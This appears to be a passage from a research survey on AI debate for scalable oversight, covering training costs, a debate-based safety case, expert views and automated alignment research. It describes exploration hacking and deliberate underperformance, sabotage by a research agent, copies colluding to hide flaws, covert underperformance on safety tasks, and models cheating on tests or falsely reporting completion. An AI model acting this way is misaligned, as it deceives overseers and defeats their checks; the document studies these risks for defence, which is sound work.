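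The comparison is different during training. Suppose the system tries eight versions of whichever turn it is training. Training the solver's turn takes 8 solutions, 8 critiques and 64 votes, or 80 calls. Training the critic's turn takes 73 calls, because all eight critiques respond to the same solution. Only half of the problems in debate train the solver, so debate uses about 153 calls (80 + 73) for each problem that does. That is slightly more than twice the 72 calls per problem needed to train without a critic.

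### What can run in parallel

Four jobs can start at once: collecting questions, adapting the software, drafting the prompts and recruiting human judges. A research institution may also need ethical approval to pay participants, as Carro's team did. The rest has to happen in order:

1. Run pilot debates and use them to correct the answer key, the rules and the instructions.
2. Fix the rules and the judge's instructions.
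3. Run the check on tasks with known answers while people judge the same transcripts.
4. Start using debate at inference time if the results are good.
5. Begin training, with some questions and human verdicts held back.

Changing the rules after the third step leaves the answer key usable but means collecting new human verdicts, because the old ones apply to a different kind of debate.

More computing power shortens some of these steps, such as running the debates, but it doesn't speed up getting answers from experts or training judges. A full debate took about 5 minutes with Elasky's Qwen models and 25 minutes with Claude Opus, and a developer can run many at once. Training skilled judges takes longer than getting expert answers. Bowman says the judges in the NYU study practised for several hours a week over several months.

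Reinforcement learning also takes a minimum amount of time, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. A developer can train with different word limits in parallel runs, but each run has to be long enough for reward hacking to appear.

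## What must hold before a developer can rely on debate for safety

A developer could pass every check described so far, complete a successful training run and still have an unsafe model. The model might have held something back during training, or it might make rare mistakes that do great damage. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets out what else the developer would have to show. The case is hypothetical, and it leaves some of the evidence blank because nobody yet knows what evidence would be needed.

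### An AI researcher in an offline datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a system slightly more capable than people to help with its own AI research. A typical task would take a person 5 to 15 working days. The company doesn't ask the system questions that depend on value judgements.

One copy of the system, the "oracle", discusses research ideas with staff and can't run code. The other copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, and it can use the machines there in any way for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the staff reset the datacentre.

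The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data or hiding bugs in code. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so the developer doesn't have to work out the model's goals. The sketch covers only the agent. The oracle would need its own safety case because it could manipulate or blackmail staff. The developer would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly cooperate.

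The team chose this setting because it is plausibly low-stakes, Paul Christiano's term for settings where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The agent's safety case contains four claims.

### Claim 1: training has come close to an equilibrium

The developer first has to show that models with realistic computing power could play close to the equilibrium of the debate game. Buhl's team would support this with a mathematical proof. The developer also has to show that training has converged, which is easier to do. Further training should bring little improvement, and the outputs should look reasonable.

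It is harder to show that training has reached the right equilibrium. It can stop at a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change in strategy but one of them would gain from a very different strategy. The team's evidence that training can find the right equilibrium is that computers can quickly solve similar games small enough to write out as a table. Debate is far too large for that, and the team calls this evidence weak. Training might also take a very long time if a model knows something from experience with many examples but can't easily turn that knowledge into a step-by-step argument.

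A proof that a winning strategy exists is not enough, because training may never find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from one verdict per question. In some cases they constructed, two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are mathematical constructions, so they don't show how often language models would have this problem. The protocol by Li and colleagues should make training easier, but the debaters still have to learn which claims the judge will accept.

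### Exploration hacking

Buhl's team thinks exploration hacking is the most likely reason for training to settle on the wrong behaviour, though they call this mostly a hunch. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. If a model uses a certain counterargument in one debate in a million, and training consists of 100,000 debates, the counterargument has only about a 10% chance of ever appearing.

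The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward by avoiding some strategies. The team suggests several ways to look for such evidence:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Take the best of many answers from a trusted model, to estimate how much the main model should be able to discover.
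- Study the model's internal workings to judge whether training stopped because of an equilibrium or a failure to explore.
- Look in the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- Deliberately build models that hold back, and test which countermeasures work on them.
- Freeze one debater, Alice, and continue training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

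The last idea fits debate particularly well, but it fails if Bob is a copy of the same model and avoids the same arguments as Alice. None of these ideas provides a guarantee yet, and the team calls this a major gap.

A complete guarantee may be too much to require. For example, if the model knew a password that the judge could check but nobody could guess, the guarantee would have to ensure that the model revealed it whenever doing so would earn a reward. Getting a model to reveal everything it knows that a judge could verify may be almost as hard as aligning it.

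In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that hold back and tested whether reinforcement learning could recover their abilities. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task imported a software package used for safety tests. The model passed about 65% of the test cases without the package and about 20% with it, and reinforcement learning barely improved the lower rate. The model kept its general knowledge but became worse at mathematical reasoning.

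The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. This helps explain why some ways of holding back worked better than others. On multiple-choice biology questions, one model tried to pick a wrong answer each time, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another always picked the shortest answer, and its accuracy didn't change.

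Instructions alone were much less effective. On a programming benchmark, a model instructed to underperform recovered its full ability within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform was still well below that level after 500.

Jang's team also found ways to detect the behaviour. A monitoring model could distinguish models that were holding back from weaker models by looking only at their final answers. Adding a little random noise to the weights briefly improved performance on the suppressed task, which revealed the hidden ability. Training on good examples restored the coding ability within about 100 steps, even when a smaller model had written the examples. But these models were easy to catch because they openly reasoned about underperforming. A developer may also have no reliable way to select good examples for tasks that need debate.

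The team also tested frontier models without training them to hold back. Given enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did this more often when they found the information in their working environment than when it was in their instructions. According to Jang and colleagues, the models can already reason strategically in this way but have little tendency to act on it.

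### Claim 2: near the equilibrium, answers are mostly correct

There is no answer key to check this claim against, so Buhl's team imagines a complete debate that covers every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each path. Such a debate would be too large to run. The developer would have to argue that ordinary debate gives nearly the same answers, and that the complete debate's answers would be true.

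The main objection to the first part is the problem of obfuscated arguments. The team responds with prover-estimator debate, but the sketch contains no evidence that real research questions are stable enough for this protocol. If they aren't, the protocol would be less useful but not less safe.

Even the complete debate might reach false conclusions. A debater could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of the subclaims wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. The team hopes that future protocols will combine the two.

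### Good human input

The second claim also depends on the judgement of the people who decide the last step of each debate. Buhl's team expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They worry mainly about systematic mistakes, because training rewards debaters for exploiting them.

People may misjudge the facts, and the judge model that stands in for them may misrepresent their judgement. To measure the first kind of error, the developer could run trial debates in maths, where the answers are known. In other fields, it could look for known biases. But results in maths may not carry over, people may have biases that nobody has identified, and it isn't clear how much systematic error is acceptable. The main worry about the second kind is that the judge model might misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps to help the debaters. The team replies that the judge doesn't have to be superhuman,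 so tests might show that it isn't capable of this.

People with a low average error rate can still misjudge many debates. Suppose they misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet. If trained debaters steer half of their debates towards that 1%, people will be wrong in half of the debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from AISI, proposes a rule that lets Bob overturn the human answers to a small share of questions, so that Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors.

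It is hard to decide which set of questions the share refers to. The developer can see which questions trained debaters raise but may not know what people's ordinary questions look like, and a low error rate on one set is weak evidence about the other. It is also hard to decide how large the share should be when there are no known answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the post was to increase it until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. This would base the limit on usefulness, so the resulting share may not be safe.

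Research since the sketch has made the problem clearer without solving it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that human evaluators had probably contributed knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five weak points in human supervision:

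- judgement that is biased and depends on context
- values that differ between people
- limited time and attention
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- limited ability to check expert work.

The AISI setting largely avoids the second by excluding questions about values, but the other four still apply.

Another response is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, which found that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Carro's team tested this with panels of seven model judges who discussed each debate after reading it. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance.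 In the identical panels, judges in a minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The debaters had not been trained to exploit the panel, so the test is little evidence of how a jury would cope with debaters that had been.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a different setting, in which a person checks the claims of a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check accepts a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a check misses 10% of false claims and people make mistakes in 5% of checks, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. Measuring the two rates separately could also help a debate developer see whether to improve the check or the training of the people who use it.

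### Claim 3: continued training keeps the error rate low

A model may behave differently once it is in use, either because the questions change or because it only pretended to have the intended goals during training. In the sketch, training therefore continues for as long as the model is in use. Every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent goes to debate, for instance on whether it is the right next step. After a set number of steps, the developer updates the model using the same rewards as before. This keeps the model under the same pressure to be honest in use as in training.

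The finished research paper gets a stricter check. A separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently catches a false paper 80% of the time, three debates miss fewer than 1% of false papers. But if each debate also wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers, three debates reject 27% of them. The debates won't be independent if they share a judge, and a flaw that the judge always overlooks will pass all of them.

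The safety case therefore holds only while the debates continue, even though a model trained by debate can answer without debating. With one critique and eight votes per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions needs 9,000 extra model calls, plus computing power for the updates. Staff have to keep comparing the judge with people as the questions change, update every copy of the model, and make sure that the agent can't switch off its own training. Buhl's team suggests that outsiders regularly check that the company is following the procedure.

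The most serious objection to this approach is that training corrects a mistake only after the model has made it. If one decision can do at most £500 of damage and the developer updates the model every 20 decisions, up to £10,000 of damage can occur before the next update. The developer may be able to accept that loss, but not the risk of a single catastrophic decision. The safety claim therefore covers only low-stakes settings.

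Continued training also exposes the model to more of the judge's errors. In many standard learning problems, 100 wrong labels over a long run cause little more than 100 additional mistakes. Lechner and colleagues proved that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. In their worst cases, a learner that would make 10 mistakes with a perfect judge can make on the order of 1,000 more if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The model's error rate could therefore stay well above the judge's, however long training continues.

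Other methods might supplement continued training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to make a deployed agent act cautiously, with formal guarantees for long sequences of actions. The method doesn't require debates or changes to training.

### Claim 4: the setting can tolerate the remaining errors

For the last claim, Buhl's team assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible and may be part of a plan. The agent could cause harm by producing false research, hiding malicious code in the files it sends out, or escaping from the datacentre. The sketch works through only the case of false research.

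The argument is that serious sabotage takes many bad actions, and the agent won't get to make that many in one run. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions per run and sabotage takes at least 30 bad ones:

| Error rate | Average bad decisions per run | Chance of 30 or more if errors are independent | Highest possible chance if errors can cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | practically zero | about 3% |
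| 1% | 10 | about 1 in 5 million | about 33% |
| 3% | 30 | about 53% | 100% |

An error rate of 1% looks very safe if the errors are independent. But a scheming model could behave perfectly in two runs, make 30 bad decisions in the third, and still average 1%. The developer therefore needs either a much lower error rate or evidence that errors don't cluster. Frequent updates help only if debate catches some of the bad decisions, and the remaining errors are likely to be the ones it misses.

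Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. If it could, three runs with 10 bad decisions each would be enough for sabotage. But the agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might follow the same plan without communicating, because they come from the same model. Continued training could also make the model more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad decisions. The team regards these as open problems and suggests looking for suspicious patterns across papers.

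Correct answers may not be enough either, because a paper could contain only true statements and still mislead readers through what it leaves out. The team's partial solution is to debate each action as well as the finished paper. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can also reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't. In the AISI setting, anything that leaves the datacentre could also reveal such information.

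Assuming the worst about the model in this way resembles AI control, a set of techniques for using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers have proposed a structure for safety cases based on control, but nobody has demonstrated such a case.

### How strong the argument is

Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer can currently make a strong argument for safety in this way, and they say much better techniques are needed by the time developers have to rely on such arguments. They are hopeful about further research, and suggest combining the argument with independent evidence, such as tests that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. Several imperfect arguments could then support one another, provided they don't share a weakness.

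Even if all four claims held, the potential damage would grow with use. With a perfect training signal, the limit on total damage grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions would double it. A fixed error rate adds damage in direct proportion to the number of decisions. A setting that is low-stakes for one research team may not be for a company that runs thousands of agents.

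The team doubts that the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever work in low-stakes settings. For those systems, it suggests debating many possible actions before the model takes any of them, so that the developer can reject bad ones. Methods for detecting exploration hacking might also help create realistic tests of how the model would behave in use. The team is far from confident in either idea. A nearer-term use would be to have early, carefully contained systems do alignment research, so that better methods are ready before the stakes rise.

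## Current practice and expert views on using debate at short notice

Buhl's team imagines an AI company that already trains its research system by debate. Companies report that they have used models to criticise other models' work and have studied debate in experiments, but in the documents described below, none reports having trained a released model by debate.

### Critics in use, debate under study

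*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) is the clearest published account of AI critics in practical use. OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. However, the models could sometimes recognise a bad summary without explaining what was wrong with it. That knowledge would be wasted in a debate, because an objection can affect the verdict only if a debater states it.

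OpenAI then trained a critic for code, which it described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and noted what a good reviewer would say about them. The critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, learned from people's ratings of its reviews. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with CriticGPT did this less often than CriticGPT alone.

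OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to give critic models like CriticGPT to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training. These models help raters in the same way that the critic in inference-time debate helps a judge. But CriticGPT had no opposing solver to answer its reviews, and its reward depended on what raters thought of them.

Google DeepMind gives debate a larger place in its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes training models well, partly through "amplified oversight" (the company's term for scalable oversight), and limiting the damage from a badly trained model through monitoring and restricted access. Debate is one of the main methods it discusses for amplified oversight. Because powerful AI might arrive early, the company wants to be able to put safety measures in place quickly at any time, so it concentrates on methods that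 fit its existing training process. In 2025, there was little evidence that debate training met that standard. The results of Kenton and colleagues came more than a year later and cover only competition maths.

Anthropic's published work on debate is also research. It includes the 2023 experiment with Claude 2 and the plan for human-judged AI debates that Bowman developed with a collaborator at the company.

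These documents are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies, which publish little about how they reward their newest models. In June 2026, Irving gave Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours a rough guess at the companies' strategy. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine training a model's character, some form of scalable oversight in which models help to supervise themselves, and a lot of monitoring. That description would fit critics and AI judges just as well as it would fit debate.

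### A plan for a company that will wait three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked what an AI company should do at a minimum if it had little time. He imagined a company that expects to build an AI as capable as its top researchers by 2027 and will accept a delay of no more than three months.

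Hobbhahn's top priorities are to keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitor it closely, and use control techniques that work even if a model is scheming. He also wants better tests, a better understanding of scheming and strong security. He puts scalable oversight in his second tier, along with research on models' internal workings. He assumes neither field will have a major breakthrough in two or three years, so he considers it "too risky of a bet" to work out the fundamentals first.

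He still wants researchers to try the existing methods on realistic tasks. He points out that the stories in the experiments by Khan and colleagues are good for demonstrating debate but have almost no relevance to safety. He suggests applying the same techniques to Anthropic's sabotage evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model can slip bugs into code without a reviewer noticing. His best guess is that debate could support an argument for safety but would not be enough on its own.

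Hobbhahn's reasons for ranking debate low apply more to debate training than to inference-time debate. Training requires a long series of runs and a word limit that nobody knows how to set without an answer key, which is a lot to attempt in three months. Adding a critic to an existing monitor requires a prompt and a few more model calls. A critic that disputes an agent's account of its own code does part of the monitoring that Hobbhahn puts in his top tier, so a developer could reasonably try it early.

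Most of the realistic testing he asked for has not been done yet. The 2026 experiments used maths, programming contests and puzzles. The November 2026 research note on deliberately flawed research came closer to his proposal, and there debate did little or no better than a lone judge. One note isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that gains on code will carry over to research.

### Irving's case for more theory

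The three people who proposed debate in 2018 now hold different views on how to make advanced AI safe. Irving says he and Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already disagreed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving was less willing to rely on this.

Irving gives an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that he worked on in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did this fairly well. When they added some poetry to its training, it still answered factual questions inoffensively but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models probably generalise better than Sparrow did, but he thinks companies rely on this too much. He expects a sharp change when models pass human ability, because people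 will no longer be able to tell whether the models' work is good, and none of today's data comes from that situation.

Debate has the same problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. His observation fits the finding by Elasky's team that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. It also means that current experiments provide little evidence about long debates, which the theory requires for the hardest questions.

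Irving also said that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. This is a fair description even after several years of progress, because his own team's protocols protect only stable arguments. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (April 2025), Jacob Pfau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, had already called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight even if no model is deceptive.

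Both are now at Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Irving is its chief scientist. Resolution brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million, much of it to pay for AI labour.

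Its founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. For debate, they would like a guarantee that with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks. They plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions about training, then change real training to match those assumptions as closely as possible.

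One of their priorities is to find out whether practical training can reach debate's safe equilibria. Learning theory might help, which is one reason for putting the two groups in one organisation. If separate teams exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is two or three years away, they have time for four to six exchanges.

Part of the case for theory is therefore that it can save time. A proof can rule out a family of protocols before anyone pays to train with them, and small experiments can test whether an obstacle predicted by theory appears in practice. However, debate has had theorems since 2018, and its first encouraging training results came from adjusting a critic's word limit, which no theorem had suggested. Theory seems more useful for showing which protocols will fail at scale than for getting one to work at short notice.

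Resolution may also struggle to test its ideas on the strongest models. Its founders expect companies to keep some of these models to themselves for long periods and share them only with outside groups that have invested heavily in security.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that current approaches to AI safety will fail. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

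In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people can't tell whether a superintelligent system's proposal will have good consequences by inspecting it, because they only partly understand the world in which those consequences would play out. He also argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

Debate partly addresses the first objection, because an opponent can point out a harmful consequence that the judge didn't foresee. This fails if the harm depends on an obfuscated argument or on a last step that people misjudge.

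The objection about coordination is harder to answer. Within a single debate, each side gains by exposing the other. But two copies of a model that want the same thing outside the debate could each give up some reward to protect it, for example by never mentioning a certain kind of flaw. This is a form of exploration hacking, and the frontier models Jang's team tested showed little tendency to do it. That result is reassuring about those models but is weak evidence about the far more capable systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

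The two men's views on using debate at short notice are closer than their opening exchange suggests. Irving thinks that scalable oversight can be made to work, but that no method now in use is sure to work at scale. He also said, when asked, that AI development should slow down now.

Christiano, the third inventor of debate, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

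Those odds apply to superintelligence and to each approach separately, so debate could still be useful on next year's models. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of being sufficient and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work is 78%. If all three failed for the same reason, such as a model that hides its abilities, the chance would stay at 40%. This is why Hobbhahn wants developers to choose defences with different weaknesses. Debate and monitoring could easily share a weakness if the same model judges the debates and reads the logs.

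Christiano would like companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. According to Patel's summary, if they don't pause, the hope is that AI systems will themselves solve the remaining problem while AI progress is accelerating.

### AI researchers on problems with a score

The best evidence that AI systems could do such research comes from problems for which a scoring method already exists. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, read the other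 agents' results and tried again.

The score combined three to five public tests. On each test, the team measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating.

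For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that attempt was. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of two points, the best would look about five points better than it really was. Chen's team therefore doesn't treat the result as a direct contest. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for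 48 hours cost roughly $960 in model use, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

A developer could use the same loop to improve parts of a debate system. Given a few hundred tasks with known answers, agents could try different judge instructions, critic prompts and length limits, and keep whatever raised the judge's macro-F1 on tasks they hadn't seen. The developer should use several kinds of task, because Chen's team found that improving a model on only one test did not produce methods that generalised.

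The harder parts of debate don't fit this loop. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. In the longer version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research of that kind.

Some questions in scalable oversight do have a score. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. A common measure for this problem is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak teacher, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. The 45% of the gap that a critic reportedly closed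 in Kenton's experiment is the same kind of figure.

Researchers can calculate such a score only on questions whose correct answers they have. An agent could raise the score by finding a method that suits those questions, and nobody would know how well the method worked on other questions.

### When the AI researcher does worse work on purpose

Chen's study measured what agents can do when they try, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a model that apparently didn't. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

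The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The problem is that the model said nothing, and the company's monitors mostly missed the drop. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Research on debate is likely to raise doubts of this kind, because it calls for critics that defend wrong solutions, solvers that hide mistakes and models that hold back during training. If an AI assistant quietly built a weak dishonest critic, a judge would pass the test too easily and the developer would think the judge was safe to train with. One check, modelled on OpenAI's matched tasks, is to give the assistant the same programming job under a neutral description and compare the results. A person should also try to mislead the judge, so that the test doesn't depend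 entirely on the assistant's effort.

### Mistakes that nobody intends

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research done by AI systems could lead a company to release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it is safe, even if every system does its best. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and three of its four authors (Buhl, Pfau and Irving) also worked on the debate safety case, so its doubts about debate come from people who have done much to develop the method.

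They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, where there is no clear standard and experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can say whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement is systematically wrong. Safety research has many tasks of this kind, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

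AI systems already cut corners on crisp tasks that are hard enough. Bowkis's team cites company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. These cases are fairly easy to catch, but on a fuzzy task, training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

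In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. For example, physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. A company that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may not get the chance to discover its mistake through later work.

Even a set of correct papers can support a false conclusion. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance its next model is scheming, then reads ten reassuring papers, each twice as likely to appear if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

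According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate protocols don't deal well with this. A person can check whether a single paper is sound, but the protocol also needs a rule for combining the papers into a conclusion. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that everyone accepts the rule in advance. In a safety assessment, much of the disagreement would be about the rule itself. Experts also differ on some of the smaller questions that the debate breaks the original question into, because these still require judgement. Debate could still help if they are easier than the original question.

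Relying on AI researchers to finish developing debate in time is therefore circular. Developers would like to use debate to supervise AI researchers, but they would need reliable AI researchers to solve debate's hardest problems. They can start by giving AI researchers the crisp tasks, where mistakes show up without debate.

Bowkis's team also proposes ways to give fuzzy tasks a known answer. One is a form of sandwiching, with experts supplying the answers. Researchers could also give the model the early notes from a research project that finished after its training data ends, then check whether its conclusions match the project's. Or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. The last two would be closer than another set of maths problems to the work that debate is supposed to supervise.

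### What faster coding changes

The effect of AI labour on the remaining work depends mainly on how quickly someone can tell whether the result is right:

| Task | How to check the result | Likely effect of AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs debates and trains two roles | tests and short trial runs | much faster |
| Prompts, judge instructions and length limits for tasks with known answers | accuracy on tasks the agents haven't seen | much faster |
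| Proofs about debate protocols | a proof checker such as Lean | faster, once people agree on the definitions |
| Planted errors for testing the judge | a list of the errors, plus a person to say whether they are realistic | partly faster |
| Expert answers and human verdicts on debates | the experts and judges themselves | little change |
| Evidence that a result carries over to tasks without answers | no direct check | unclear |
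| Judging whether all the evidence makes a system safe | human judgement, with known biases | faster to write, harder to trust |

Proofs are a mixed case. AI systems have become strong at mathematics, and software can check each step of a formal proof. But Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of the subject, and this has already been a problem for debate, whose first definition of stability was faulty. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the arguments models give about real research fit that definition.

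AI labour can also make the slow tasks slower. Agents that produce 150 methods in two days leave people with far more to review, and reviewers under time pressure catch fewer mistakes. Bowkis's team proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the condensed version, and its success would be the condensed version's score. Resolution plans to use AI labour heavily, but its founders say they aren't confident that automated research will succeed in time, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.
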